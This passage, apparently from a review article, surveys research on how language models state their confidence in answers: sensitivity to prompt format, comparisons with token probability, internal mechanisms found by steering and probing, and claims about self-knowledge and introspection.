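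In one format, the model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. In another, it chose from five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to fixed probabilities. In the last, it could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. Before the study, the researchers decided to count confidence as stable if the rank correlation between every pair of formats was at least 0.60.

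No two of the three measures were strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the decision to pass, and −0.069 between numbers and the decision to pass.

Much of the problem was in the stated confidence scores, since 13,121 of the 15,000 were 90 or higher. The models still passed on 26.8% of those questions, or about 3,500 times, although under this scoring an answer is worthwhile whenever its chance of being right is above two-thirds. Passing may often have been the better choice, since the models got only 28% right on the 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues used to compare different signals.

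A model offered the option to pass has to make a decision, not just state a belief, so one that treated mistakes as especially bad could pass at 90% confidence without contradicting itself. Comparing numbers with labels is fairer because both express how likely the answer is to be right, and their correlation was only 0.126.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared the labels with a probe and with agreement among ten sampled answers. Resolution measures how well a signal sorts answers into groups that differ in accuracy.

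| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The labels had the lowest calibration error but only half the resolution of sampling agreement. The researchers measured that error after using graded examples to convert the labels into calibrated probabilities, separately for each model and question set. After that step, even a model that always chose the same label would have a low error, because the label would in effect stand for the model's average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set compared, the calibrated confidence never went above 50%.

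### Small changes in the number

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, seem to report the opposite. They tested 11 models, mostly much larger than those in the Qwen2.5 study, on four sets of factual questions. For each question, they measured how much the stated confidence varied across different wordings, and then computed:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation across wordings

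The stated confidence typically moved by 1.4 percentage points when the request for an answer was reworded in ten ways, and by 8.7 points when the request for a confidence was reworded in seven ways. These changes correspond to scores of 0.986 and 0.913, which are not correlations.

The score of 0.986 comes from a mild test. The model answered the question and then received a separate request for its confidence, and that request was not reworded. Xia and colleagues also counted only the question wordings that produced the same answer as the standard wording (64% to 88% of them, depending on the question set). The requests for confidence in those cases were therefore nearly identical.

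The score of 0.913 comes from a harder test that mixed two kinds of change. Some prompts changed only the scale or swapped "probability" for "confidence" or "certainty", while others asked the model to pick from 13 phrases. The replies correlated better when only the scale or a single word changed than when numbers were compared with phrases. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable, especially when the phrases came as a lettered list.

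High averages can also hide extreme cases. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers to ten wordings of a question about the element with the symbol Ti, but it stated 100% confidence in five of the answers and 0% in the other five.

Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the confidence in the largest and smallest groups. After allowing for variation within the largest group, stated confidence differed by only 3 to 8 points on average, depending on the question set, while P(True) differed by 18 to 28 points.

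The difference in stated confidence was also about the same when only one of the two answers was right (8.9 points) as when both were right or both were wrong (8.4). The difference in P(True) rose from 23 points to 35 when only one was right. So stated confidence was steady partly because it hardly depended on the answer.

Xia and colleagues simulated how well a model can score this way. They gave each question a random difficulty and had the simulated model state its exact chance of answering that question correctly, whichever answer it was judging. The model had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

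### How both results can hold

The two studies measure agreement differently. Suppose a model states confidences of 95, 90, 95 and 90 on four questions, and a reworded prompt changes these to 90, 95, 90 and 95. Each confidence moves by only five points, so the robustness score is 0.975, but the order reverses, so the correlation is −1. When nearly all the replies are between 90 and 100, as in Ghosh and colleagues' study, a shift of a few points can easily change which answers receive the highest confidence.

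Models that hardly vary their replies therefore get higher robustness scores. When Xia and colleagues reworded the request for an answer, GPT-4o scored 0.962, below the average of 0.986. But its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than average, with an AUROC of 0.70. Across all the models and the ten ways of estimating confidence that they tested, higher robustness tended to go with a lower AUROC.

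Different cutoffs can also limit how high a correlation can be. If the numbers and the pass decisions in Ghosh and colleagues' study had put all the questions in the same order and differed only in their cutoff, the models would have passed on every question with a number below 90 (12.5% of the total) and on 26.8% of the rest. Counting each number only as above or below 90 would then give a correlation of about 0.50. Two formats that agreed perfectly on the order could therefore have missed the 0.60 target, although finer differences between the numbers could raise the figure.

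But a ceiling can't turn a positive correlation negative. The −0.069 may partly come from combining models, since Ghosh and colleagues appear to have calculated one correlation for all five. If one model stated very high numbers but often passed on questions, while another stated slightly lower numbers and rarely passed, the combined correlation could be negative even if each model's replies were consistent. Calculating the correlation separately for each model would be more informative.

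The studies also used different models and prompts. Small models can react to almost any change, and in Zhao and colleagues' tests even extra spaces altered which questions two of them flagged. Ghosh and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and changed the whole format, while Xia and colleagues' highest score comes from paraphrases alone. The choice of wordings also had a large effect in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the agreement figures on PopQA more than doubled with a different set of prompts.

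The second premise seems true for format changes in small models and is less certain for simple paraphrases in large ones. Neither study included the frontier models of late 2026, which may be more stable.

### Token probability also depends on the prompt

An answer's token probability depends partly on the text before it, although researchers often use this probability as a stand-in for the model's inner confidence and treat the stated confidence as wrong when the two differ. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested this dependence with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability.

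The stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 throughout. The last column shows how far this was ahead of or behind token probability.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability | Lead of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.568 | +0.134 |
| The question, with "Answer:" in the model's message | 0.549 | +0.153 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 | −0.019 |
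| The full prompt, which also asks for a confidence | 0.757 | −0.055 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better in the first two rows and slightly worse in the last two. Most of the change came from asking for a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence. One plausible reason is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so it is unlikely to open with just "Canberra" even if it knows the answer. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt.

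Whether the researchers read the probabilities after the bare question or after the full prompt changed which signal had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, by margins too large to put down to chance. It also changed which signal had the lower calibration error in 8 of the 20. The shift also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. A stricter rule for marking answers changed the gap in calibration error by 0.181 with the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the full prompt.

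To decide whether to trust a model's own answer, it makes most sense to read the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer. Under that prompt, token probability ranked answers better on average than stated confidence did. Any claim that one measure is better than the other should therefore specify the prompt used for each. A low correlation between the two is also weak evidence that the stated confidence is the inaccurate one.

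Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models' stated confidence was 11.4 points higher for the main form than for the first alternative, although both were right. Over all four question sets, stated confidence was only 5.6 points higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong one from another model. The wrong answer got the higher rating in 22% of pairs and the same rating in 46%.

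An answer's wording can therefore matter more than whether it is right. Familiarity may explain this, since the main form matched the model's own correct answer 77% of the time and the alternative only 18%. It may also explain why Xia and colleagues found little change between different forms of the same answer, because the models had written all of those forms themselves.

### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

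Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested social framing by putting a short remark before the prompt. Some remarks were critical, such as a claim that the last answer was full of mistakes. Others were approving, such as a claim that it was perfect, or irrelevant, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy." They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, apparently without chat training, on eight tasks.

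| Text added to the prompt | Average confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised the stated confidence and weakened its link with token probability. The instruction to match token probabilities did not significantly change either.

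Criticism raised the models' confidence by about as much as irrelevant remarks did, although it should have lowered it if the models were responding to the content. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from having any extra text in the prompt. Only the further rise after approval, about 0.15 points on the ten-point scale, might reflect the praise itself. The effects are small, and chat models may respond differently because their training makes them more sensitive to users' opinions.

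The correlation may be weaker because replies closer to the top of the scale have less room to vary. The extra text may also have changed the token probabilities, as Kim and Kang's results suggest.

Example scores in the prompt also affected the models' stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues gave two sample questions the same confidence score, the models' own scores varied less. Including a very high score pushed the models towards 8, 9 and 10. An example such as "Confidence: 95", added only to show the format, may therefore influence the score a model gives.

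### Repeating the same prompt

Repeating the same prompt shows how much of the disagreement between wordings is chance. If a model's stated confidence moves by ten points when the prompt hasn't changed, a ten-point difference between two wordings means little. Kim and Kang removed most of this variation by having their models always pick the most probable token. When they gave a model its own answer to rate again, its confidence changed by at most 2.2 points on average in any combination of model and question set. Chance therefore can't explain the 11-point difference between two forms of the same answer.

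Chat services usually allow some randomness, and the variation can be useful. In another test, Zhang and colleagues put each question from their eight tasks to GPT-4.1-nano 16 times and took a vote. A simple majority was right 73.1% of the time. When they asked for a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer and weighted the votes by it, accuracy rose to 78.3%. With only three levels of confidence, it was 75.3%. This suggests that the model tended to state more confidence on the attempts it got right. However, the weighted votes used different prompts from the simple vote, so the answers themselves may have improved. An unweighted vote on the same replies would show how much the weights contributed.

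In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026) used newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model reasoned about each question five times, then saw each piece of its reasoning and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the average, lowest value and spread of these five numbers. Across three sets of exam questions, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.69 for Gemini and 0.65 to 0.76 for Claude.

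The combined score added information to two other signals in only 6 of 18 tests. This was a demanding comparison, because one of those signals appears to depend on a judge with access to the right answer, which ordinary users wouldn't have. The reasoning also differed each time, so this was not pure repetition. A better test would keep the answer and its reasoning fixed and ask the model for its confidence many times.

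Averaging over repeated calls with the same wording removes only random variation. If that wording makes a model overconfident, it will do so on every call, so averaging out the effect requires varying the wording too.

### Whether asking changes later answers

Asking a model for its confidence might also change its answers. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, had six models answer yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then spent up to four turns trying to persuade them of the wrong answer. In half of the tests, the models also gave a confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. The researchers had expected this to make the models harder to persuade, because people who reflect on an attitude tend to hold it more strongly.

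Asking the models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. That count is weak evidence by itself, because 18 coin tosses produce at least 12 heads about 12% of the time. The results for individual models are more convincing. Qwen2.5-72B became easier to persuade in all 21 of its tests, by 6 to 25 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B resisted persuasion on 61.1% of the hate-speech questions under the standard method, but on only 4.9% when it also had to state its confidence.

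Some small models moved the other way. On general facts, Mistral 7B's score for resisting persuasion rose from 8.9% to 45.2%. The scoring may inflate such gains, because Huang and colleagues counted a failure only when a model started with the right answer and then gave it up. A model that got more questions wrong at the start would seem harder to persuade, and asking a model to state its confidence can make its first answers worse. After further training to resist persuasion, Mistral 7B's first answer was right on 91.9% of questions, but on only 79.1% when it also had to state its confidence. A difference of that size would explain only part of the rise.

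Huang and colleagues suggest that the request may bring out doubts the model would not otherwise express, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep to an answer. Asking for an unrelated number, such as a rating of how long the question is, would help distinguish between these explanations.

The effect seems much smaller when there is no attempt at persuasion. Zhang and colleagues removed the request for a confidence from their prompts for 30 models on eight tasks, and accuracy stayed almost the same. Token probabilities changed slightly in the models without chat training, and not significantly in the others. Asking for a confidence therefore seems fairly safe for a single question, but in a longer conversation it may be better to ask in a separate chat, so that the request can't affect the rest of the conversation.

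## What inside the model produces the stated confidence

A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the request is worded. But it also tends to be somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it must draw on some information in the model. Researchers disagree about what that information is. If the number measures something other than the chance of being right, a better prompt or scale may only measure that other thing more precisely.

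### Four accounts of the same number

Psychologists debate a similar question about people. On a *first-order* account, confidence directly reflects the evidence that produced the choice. On a *second-order* account, a further process evaluates the choice and can use other information, which would explain how people notice a mistake just after making it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, with token probability as the first-order evidence.

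Later work adds two possibilities. The model might be stating how ready it is to stand by its answer, or it might be estimating the question's difficulty as an outsider would. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes one model's confidence from a question's difficulty for a reference group, since a model can be sure of its answer to a question that most of the group would get wrong.

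| Account | What the stated confidence reflects | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | The probability of the answer's tokens | Token probability explains most of the variation in stated confidence |
| Evaluation | A separate judgement of how well the answer fits the question | Stated confidence contains information that token probability lacks |
| Commitment | Readiness to stand by the answer | Stated confidence predicts whether the model will later withhold the answer better than it predicts correctness |
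| Outside view | How hard the question is in general | Another model can predict the errors just as well |

### Finding where the model stores its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also wanted to know when a model works out its confidence. It might do so only when asked, or it might evaluate each answer automatically and look up the result later.

A language model processes text in layers. At every token, each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses as input. Through a mechanism called attention, the computation at each token can use information from earlier tokens but never from later ones.

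The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. The prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:". Because the line break comes before the instructions, its activations can't reflect the request for a confidence rating. If the model computes its confidence only when asked, those activations should contain no confidence estimate for researchers to change.

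*Steering* means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations. The researchers averaged the activations for high-confidence answers, subtracted the average for low-confidence ones, and added the difference while the model processed other questions. Adding this pattern at the line break raised the stated confidence, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, where the model writes its rating, had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

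*Patching* is the corrupt-and-restore method that Fu and colleagues used on judgements made before answering. Here the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average from other questions, which made the model choose the lowest rating. They then restored the original activations at one position in one layer. Restoring them at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the following token recovered none. Patching the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but that is less informative because the model produces its rating directly from there.

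The researchers swapped activations between questions to test whether the line break holds a judgement of the answer or only its content, such as "Canberra". Moving the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects, so the line break seems to carry a confidence that can be moved from one question to another.

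Finally, the researchers *blocked attention* between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Preventing the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect in layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that the model evaluates the answer, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

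The line break is probably not the only route from the answer to the rating. With the longer prompt, preventing every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of the ratings. When only the line break could attend to the answer, 40% still changed. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, overwriting the line-break activations with an average had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning also contained the information. But patching and swapping at the line break still worked in that model. Most of the findings also held in Qwen2.5-7B and with numerical ratings.

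Models also may not evaluate their answers this way without prompting. The prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before, which may itself encourage an evaluation. The experiments also kept the wording fixed within each format, so they don't show whether rewording the request changes the stored evaluation or only how the model expresses it.

### More than token probability

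These experiments are strong evidence that the model does not simply read its stated confidence off the answer's token probabilities. For Gemma 3 27B, six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The line-break activations explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and overwriting the position just before the answer, which directly produces the answer's first token, did not change the rating.

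The comparison between 10% and 38% somewhat favours the activations, because it sets thousands of activation values against only six numbers. More importantly, the extra information may not be about correctness. The separate evaluation didn't make Gemma's stated confidence better than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, since stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 and token probability had 0.75.

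### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes what the additional information might be. In the first phase of his experiment, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence in a separate step, with no mention of abstaining. In the second phase, the model sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a (fictitious) user or say "I don't know". The same confidence can then be scored as a predictor of two things:

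gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means that confidence predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

Kumaran tested four models that were not reasoning at length (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The medians below cover all eight combinations of model and question set, but the median for numbers leaves out one combination in which nearly every reply was 100.

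| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Range of the gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence as a phrase | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Confidence as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Four reasoning models tested on four question sets gave a similar result. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. The median gap for token probability, which was available in only seven combinations, was −0.03.

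A positive gap doesn't by itself show that confidence measures commitment. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 70% and gives the rest. Its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the AUROC for correctness is 0.65, the gap between the two is 0.35, even if the rating is only an imperfect estimate of correctness.

Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can predict. If an answer's token probability predicts a rating of 80% and the model states 95%, the remainder is +15 points. For confidence stated as a phrase, this remainder predicted the later decision in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, no better than chance. By contrast, when the part of token probability that stated confidence can predict was removed, the remainder predicted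 both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

He concludes that stated confidence combines evidence about the answer with a separate readiness to commit. He argues that if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor the later decision to give the answer. But this holds only if the same noise doesn't also affect the decision. A false belief, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, can both raise a model's rating and lead it to give the answer to the user. Across many questions, such mistakes would predict the decision but not correctness, as the remainder does.

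The confidence rating and the abstention decision are also alike in that both ask the model to judge a finished answer, while token probability is measured as the model answers. The result held with a more neutral abstention prompt and after controlling for correctness and question difficulty, but the same error could still affect both the rating and the decision. The data show convincingly that stated confidence is more closely related to the model's later behaviour than to whether the answer is correct, but they don't show that the model has a readiness to commit that is separate from its (often mistaken) view of the answer.

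The internal evidence is ambiguous in the same way. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained probes on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt. One probe had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, well above the roughly 0.82 from all three confidence signals combined. Another had an AUROC of only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision to abstain appeared only with the answer.

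Kumaran then took the steering pattern for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the pattern for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with the remaining pattern made it abstain more often, which shows that something specific to stated confidence can influence the decision to abstain. He could not run a clear version of the test on Gemma 3 because its two patterns were too similar.

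### From confidence to abstention

If confidence influences when a model abstains, its "I don't know" is more than a phrase learned for certain topics. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether it does, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it was given a fifth option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right.

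GPT-4o's token probability in the first test, rescaled to match its accuracy, predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%. Stated confidence independently helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, so the models may have abstained on some questions because they judged that none of the options was correct.

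In Gemma 3 27B, steering moved the abstention rate from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Without steering, the rate was 28.2%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This effect is large, but its meaning is less clear. The researchers built the steering pattern by comparing questions on the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for option 5, the abstention option. The pattern may therefore contain a direct preference for or against option 5, along with any general confidence. The paper attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real answers, but for a model that picks the most probable option, that shift is almost the same thing as abstaining less.

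The researchers also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o responded to the threshold but abstained far too often. At a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time when its rescaled token probability was 80%, where a model following the instruction should nearly always answer. Gemma 3 hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers used the most effective of 20 paraphrases. A model is therefore unlikely to apply a numerical threshold in a prompt as written.

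In these tests, activations just before Gemma 3 answered explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence, which seems to conflict with the finding that confidence appears after the answer. The likely reason is that in a multiple-choice test the model has already read every possible answer and can evaluate them, while in an open question there is no answer yet to evaluate. Steering before the answer could also change abstention because abstaining was one of the answers.

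### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but fail to use it when they state a confidence. They used three prompts, asking for only an answer, only the model's confidence that it could answer correctly, or both.

They trained one probe on the activations under the first prompt to predict how often the model would get each question right in 50 attempts, and another on the activations under the second prompt to predict the confidence it stated. Each probe defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the version of Qwen2.5-7B without chat training, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer.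 On new questions, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

The low cosine is weaker evidence than it appears. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Two probes can also have very different directions and still give similar predictions if the activations they use tend to rise and fall together. The probes also came from different prompts, so they may differ partly because answering a question is a different task from rating oneself. Comparing the two probes' predictions on the same questions would be a more direct test.

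Miao and Ungar also calculated the directions by subtracting average activations. The cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to +0.26 in layer 21 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 in layer 15 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. They call this "reasoning contamination" and recommend asking for the confidence separately. Their result may not apply to models that reason at length before stating a confidence, since Podolak and Verma found that such reasoning made DeepSeek-R1-32B's stated confidence much more informative.

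The confidence direction has a causal effect on the confidence a model states. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along it moved the average confidence stated on maths problems from 18% to 86%. Miao and Ungar used this effect to correct stated confidence. A probe estimates the model's accuracy, and steering then moves the stated confidence towards that estimate. They report that calibration improved four- to sevenfold.

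Other studies support the more modest claim that a model's activations contain information missing from its stated confidence. Kale found that, on open models, probes beat stated confidence in all three subject areas he tested. In most layers, probes trained on activations from after the solution were also better calibrated than probes trained on activations from before it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small set of components in the middle and late layers of two small models.

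### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

The doubt about general difficulty applies to probes too, so their success doesn't show that a model has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same text lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an ability that only looks like privileged access. A model could identify its sampling temperature, a setting for how randomly it chooses words, from a sentence it had just written, but another model could identify it equally well from the same sentence.

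*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions each of them would get right, given either the question alone or the question and the answer. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model making the prediction | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, answer shown | Llama's results, answer shown |
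|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor in every column, including those for Llama's results. Subtracting the other model's AUROC on each model's results from that model's own AUROC, then averaging the two differences, separates self-knowledge from this general strength. The average advantage for a model predicting its own results is about +0.01 with the question alone and −0.02 with the answer shown.

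The paper's main comparison is of accuracy. Llama correctly predicted its own results 77.6% of the time, and Qwen correctly predicted Llama's results 78.2% of the time. Llama got about 78% of the exam questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well. The AUROCs are better evidence and support the same conclusion.

Without any training, five smaller models had an average AUROC of 0.685 when predicting their own results and 0.694 when predicting those of the others. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every model. A strong predictor may do well because it knows the right answer, though, which could hide a small amount of self-knowledge in a weaker one.

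Xiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the combined past results of eight models. It predicted its own correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's results (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835). In a related test, removing the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what helps predict an error therefore seems to apply to many models.

#### When models disagree

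Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reply in *Masked by Consensus* that models of similar size succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions. If Llama's activations contain a private sign that Llama knows an answer, it will usually predict Qwen's success too. An outside observer can then predict a model's success as well as the model itself can, even if both have private information.

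Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's, taken from the question alone. They then compared the probes on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better. Across four models, the advantage in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 on TriviaQA and 0.015 to 0.025 on HotpotQA. There was no advantage in maths. The factual advantage grew in deeper layers, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has recalled the fact.

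This choice of questions probably exaggerates the advantage. When only one of the two models is right, any sign in Llama's activations that Llama knows the answer misleads a probe that uses them to predict whether Qwen is right. But this could happen only if the activations carried information specific to Llama. The study is therefore evidence that models have a small amount of private information about their factual recall, similar to what Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022. It doesn't show that models use this information when they state a confidence.

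*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models tended to state a confidence of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to how famous the subject was, but models were slightly more confident about facts they had answered correctly before, which explained about 2% of the variation. Claude's confidence tracked fame and actual knowledge about equally, while GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama were more sensitive to fame.

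A model can have different strengths from other models without having direct access to them. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimated confidence from records of a model's past attempts. Even after allowing for how many of three other models had solved each problem, these estimates ranked attempts better than stated confidence did, by 0.05. Another model's record didn't provide the same information. A record of a model's own results can therefore reveal its particular strengths better than asking the model.

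#### Evidence from introspection research

Studies of other kinds of self-knowledge have had mixed results. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of grammar matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

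*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did. But in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both were given the same record of that behaviour. The correlations were 0.28 for the outside model and 0.19 for the model itself.

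*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's advantage in predicting its own answers, even if real, comes from using the same learned concepts to predict an answer as to give one. This doesn't require the model to monitor its own processing, just as someone can predict their answer to a sum by doing the sum.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard for introspection. A report must depend on internal states that the input doesn't reveal, and it must come from a representation *of* those states. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports would often be right, but they wouldn't come from a representation of the model's internal states.

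In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers secretly altered the activations of eight models. Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 62% in its reports when its activations had been altered and 86% when the researchers had only pretended to alter them. Only one of the other seven models showed any such effect. Someone reading only the prompt couldn't have told the two cases apart, so Qwen's confidence did reflect an internal event. But here too, the model may have been less confident simply because the alteration made its next token harder to choose.

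### How the accounts fit together

The least plausible of the four accounts is that stated confidence is purely a readout of token probability, at least for short factual answers in the open models whose internals researchers have examined. The two still correlate, probably because both depend on whether the model has recalled something relevant.

The evaluation and outside-view accounts are compatible. Evaluating a finished answer means judging a fact about the world, so another model could do it from the same text. The evaluation can be distinct from token probability and stored automatically even if it contains no special knowledge about the model that made it. The model's private information about its own recall may add a little, mainly on factual questions.

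The commitment account is also compatible with evaluation, because one stored judgement could determine both the stated confidence and the decision to give the answer. Changing the stakes could distinguish this account from the one in which stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. If researchers tell a model, before it rates an answer, that a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should withhold more answers. Its stated confidence should also fall if it reflects readiness to commit, but stay the same if it estimates correctness. Kumaran collected his confidence ratings without mentioning the later decision, so his experiment doesn't include this comparison, but adding it would require only one more prompt.

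## Why replies pile up on one side, and what can be corrected

A model that replies "Yes" or "95%" about almost every question may be able to answer most of them correctly. The replies suggest bias when they are the same for questions it gets wrong, as Gemini 3 Flash's mostly were on trivia. Other models give doubtful replies about nearly every question, including those they can answer. Researchers have proposed several causes for these biases, and more than one may affect the same model.

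### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks reward a lucky guess but not "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, declining to answer is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but could still score it below a fair reply that contained invented details. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that guess. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several newer training methods that reward models for declining to answer, but notes that most evaluation still marks answers as either right or wrong.

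This argument explains why a model answers, but not why it then claims to be sure. A grader that checks only the answer ignores the stated confidence, so a model could guess, honestly add "30%", and lose nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) argues similarly that a training reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it has no built-in bias towards high or low values.

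In practice, confidence can still rise when the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for right answers only, and asked for its confidence only when they tested it. On six question sets unlike the training data, it got 53.9% right, with an ECE of 0.46 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same ECE and AUROC. Before this training, the ECE was 0.40, with almost the same accuracy.

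### Training on human preferences

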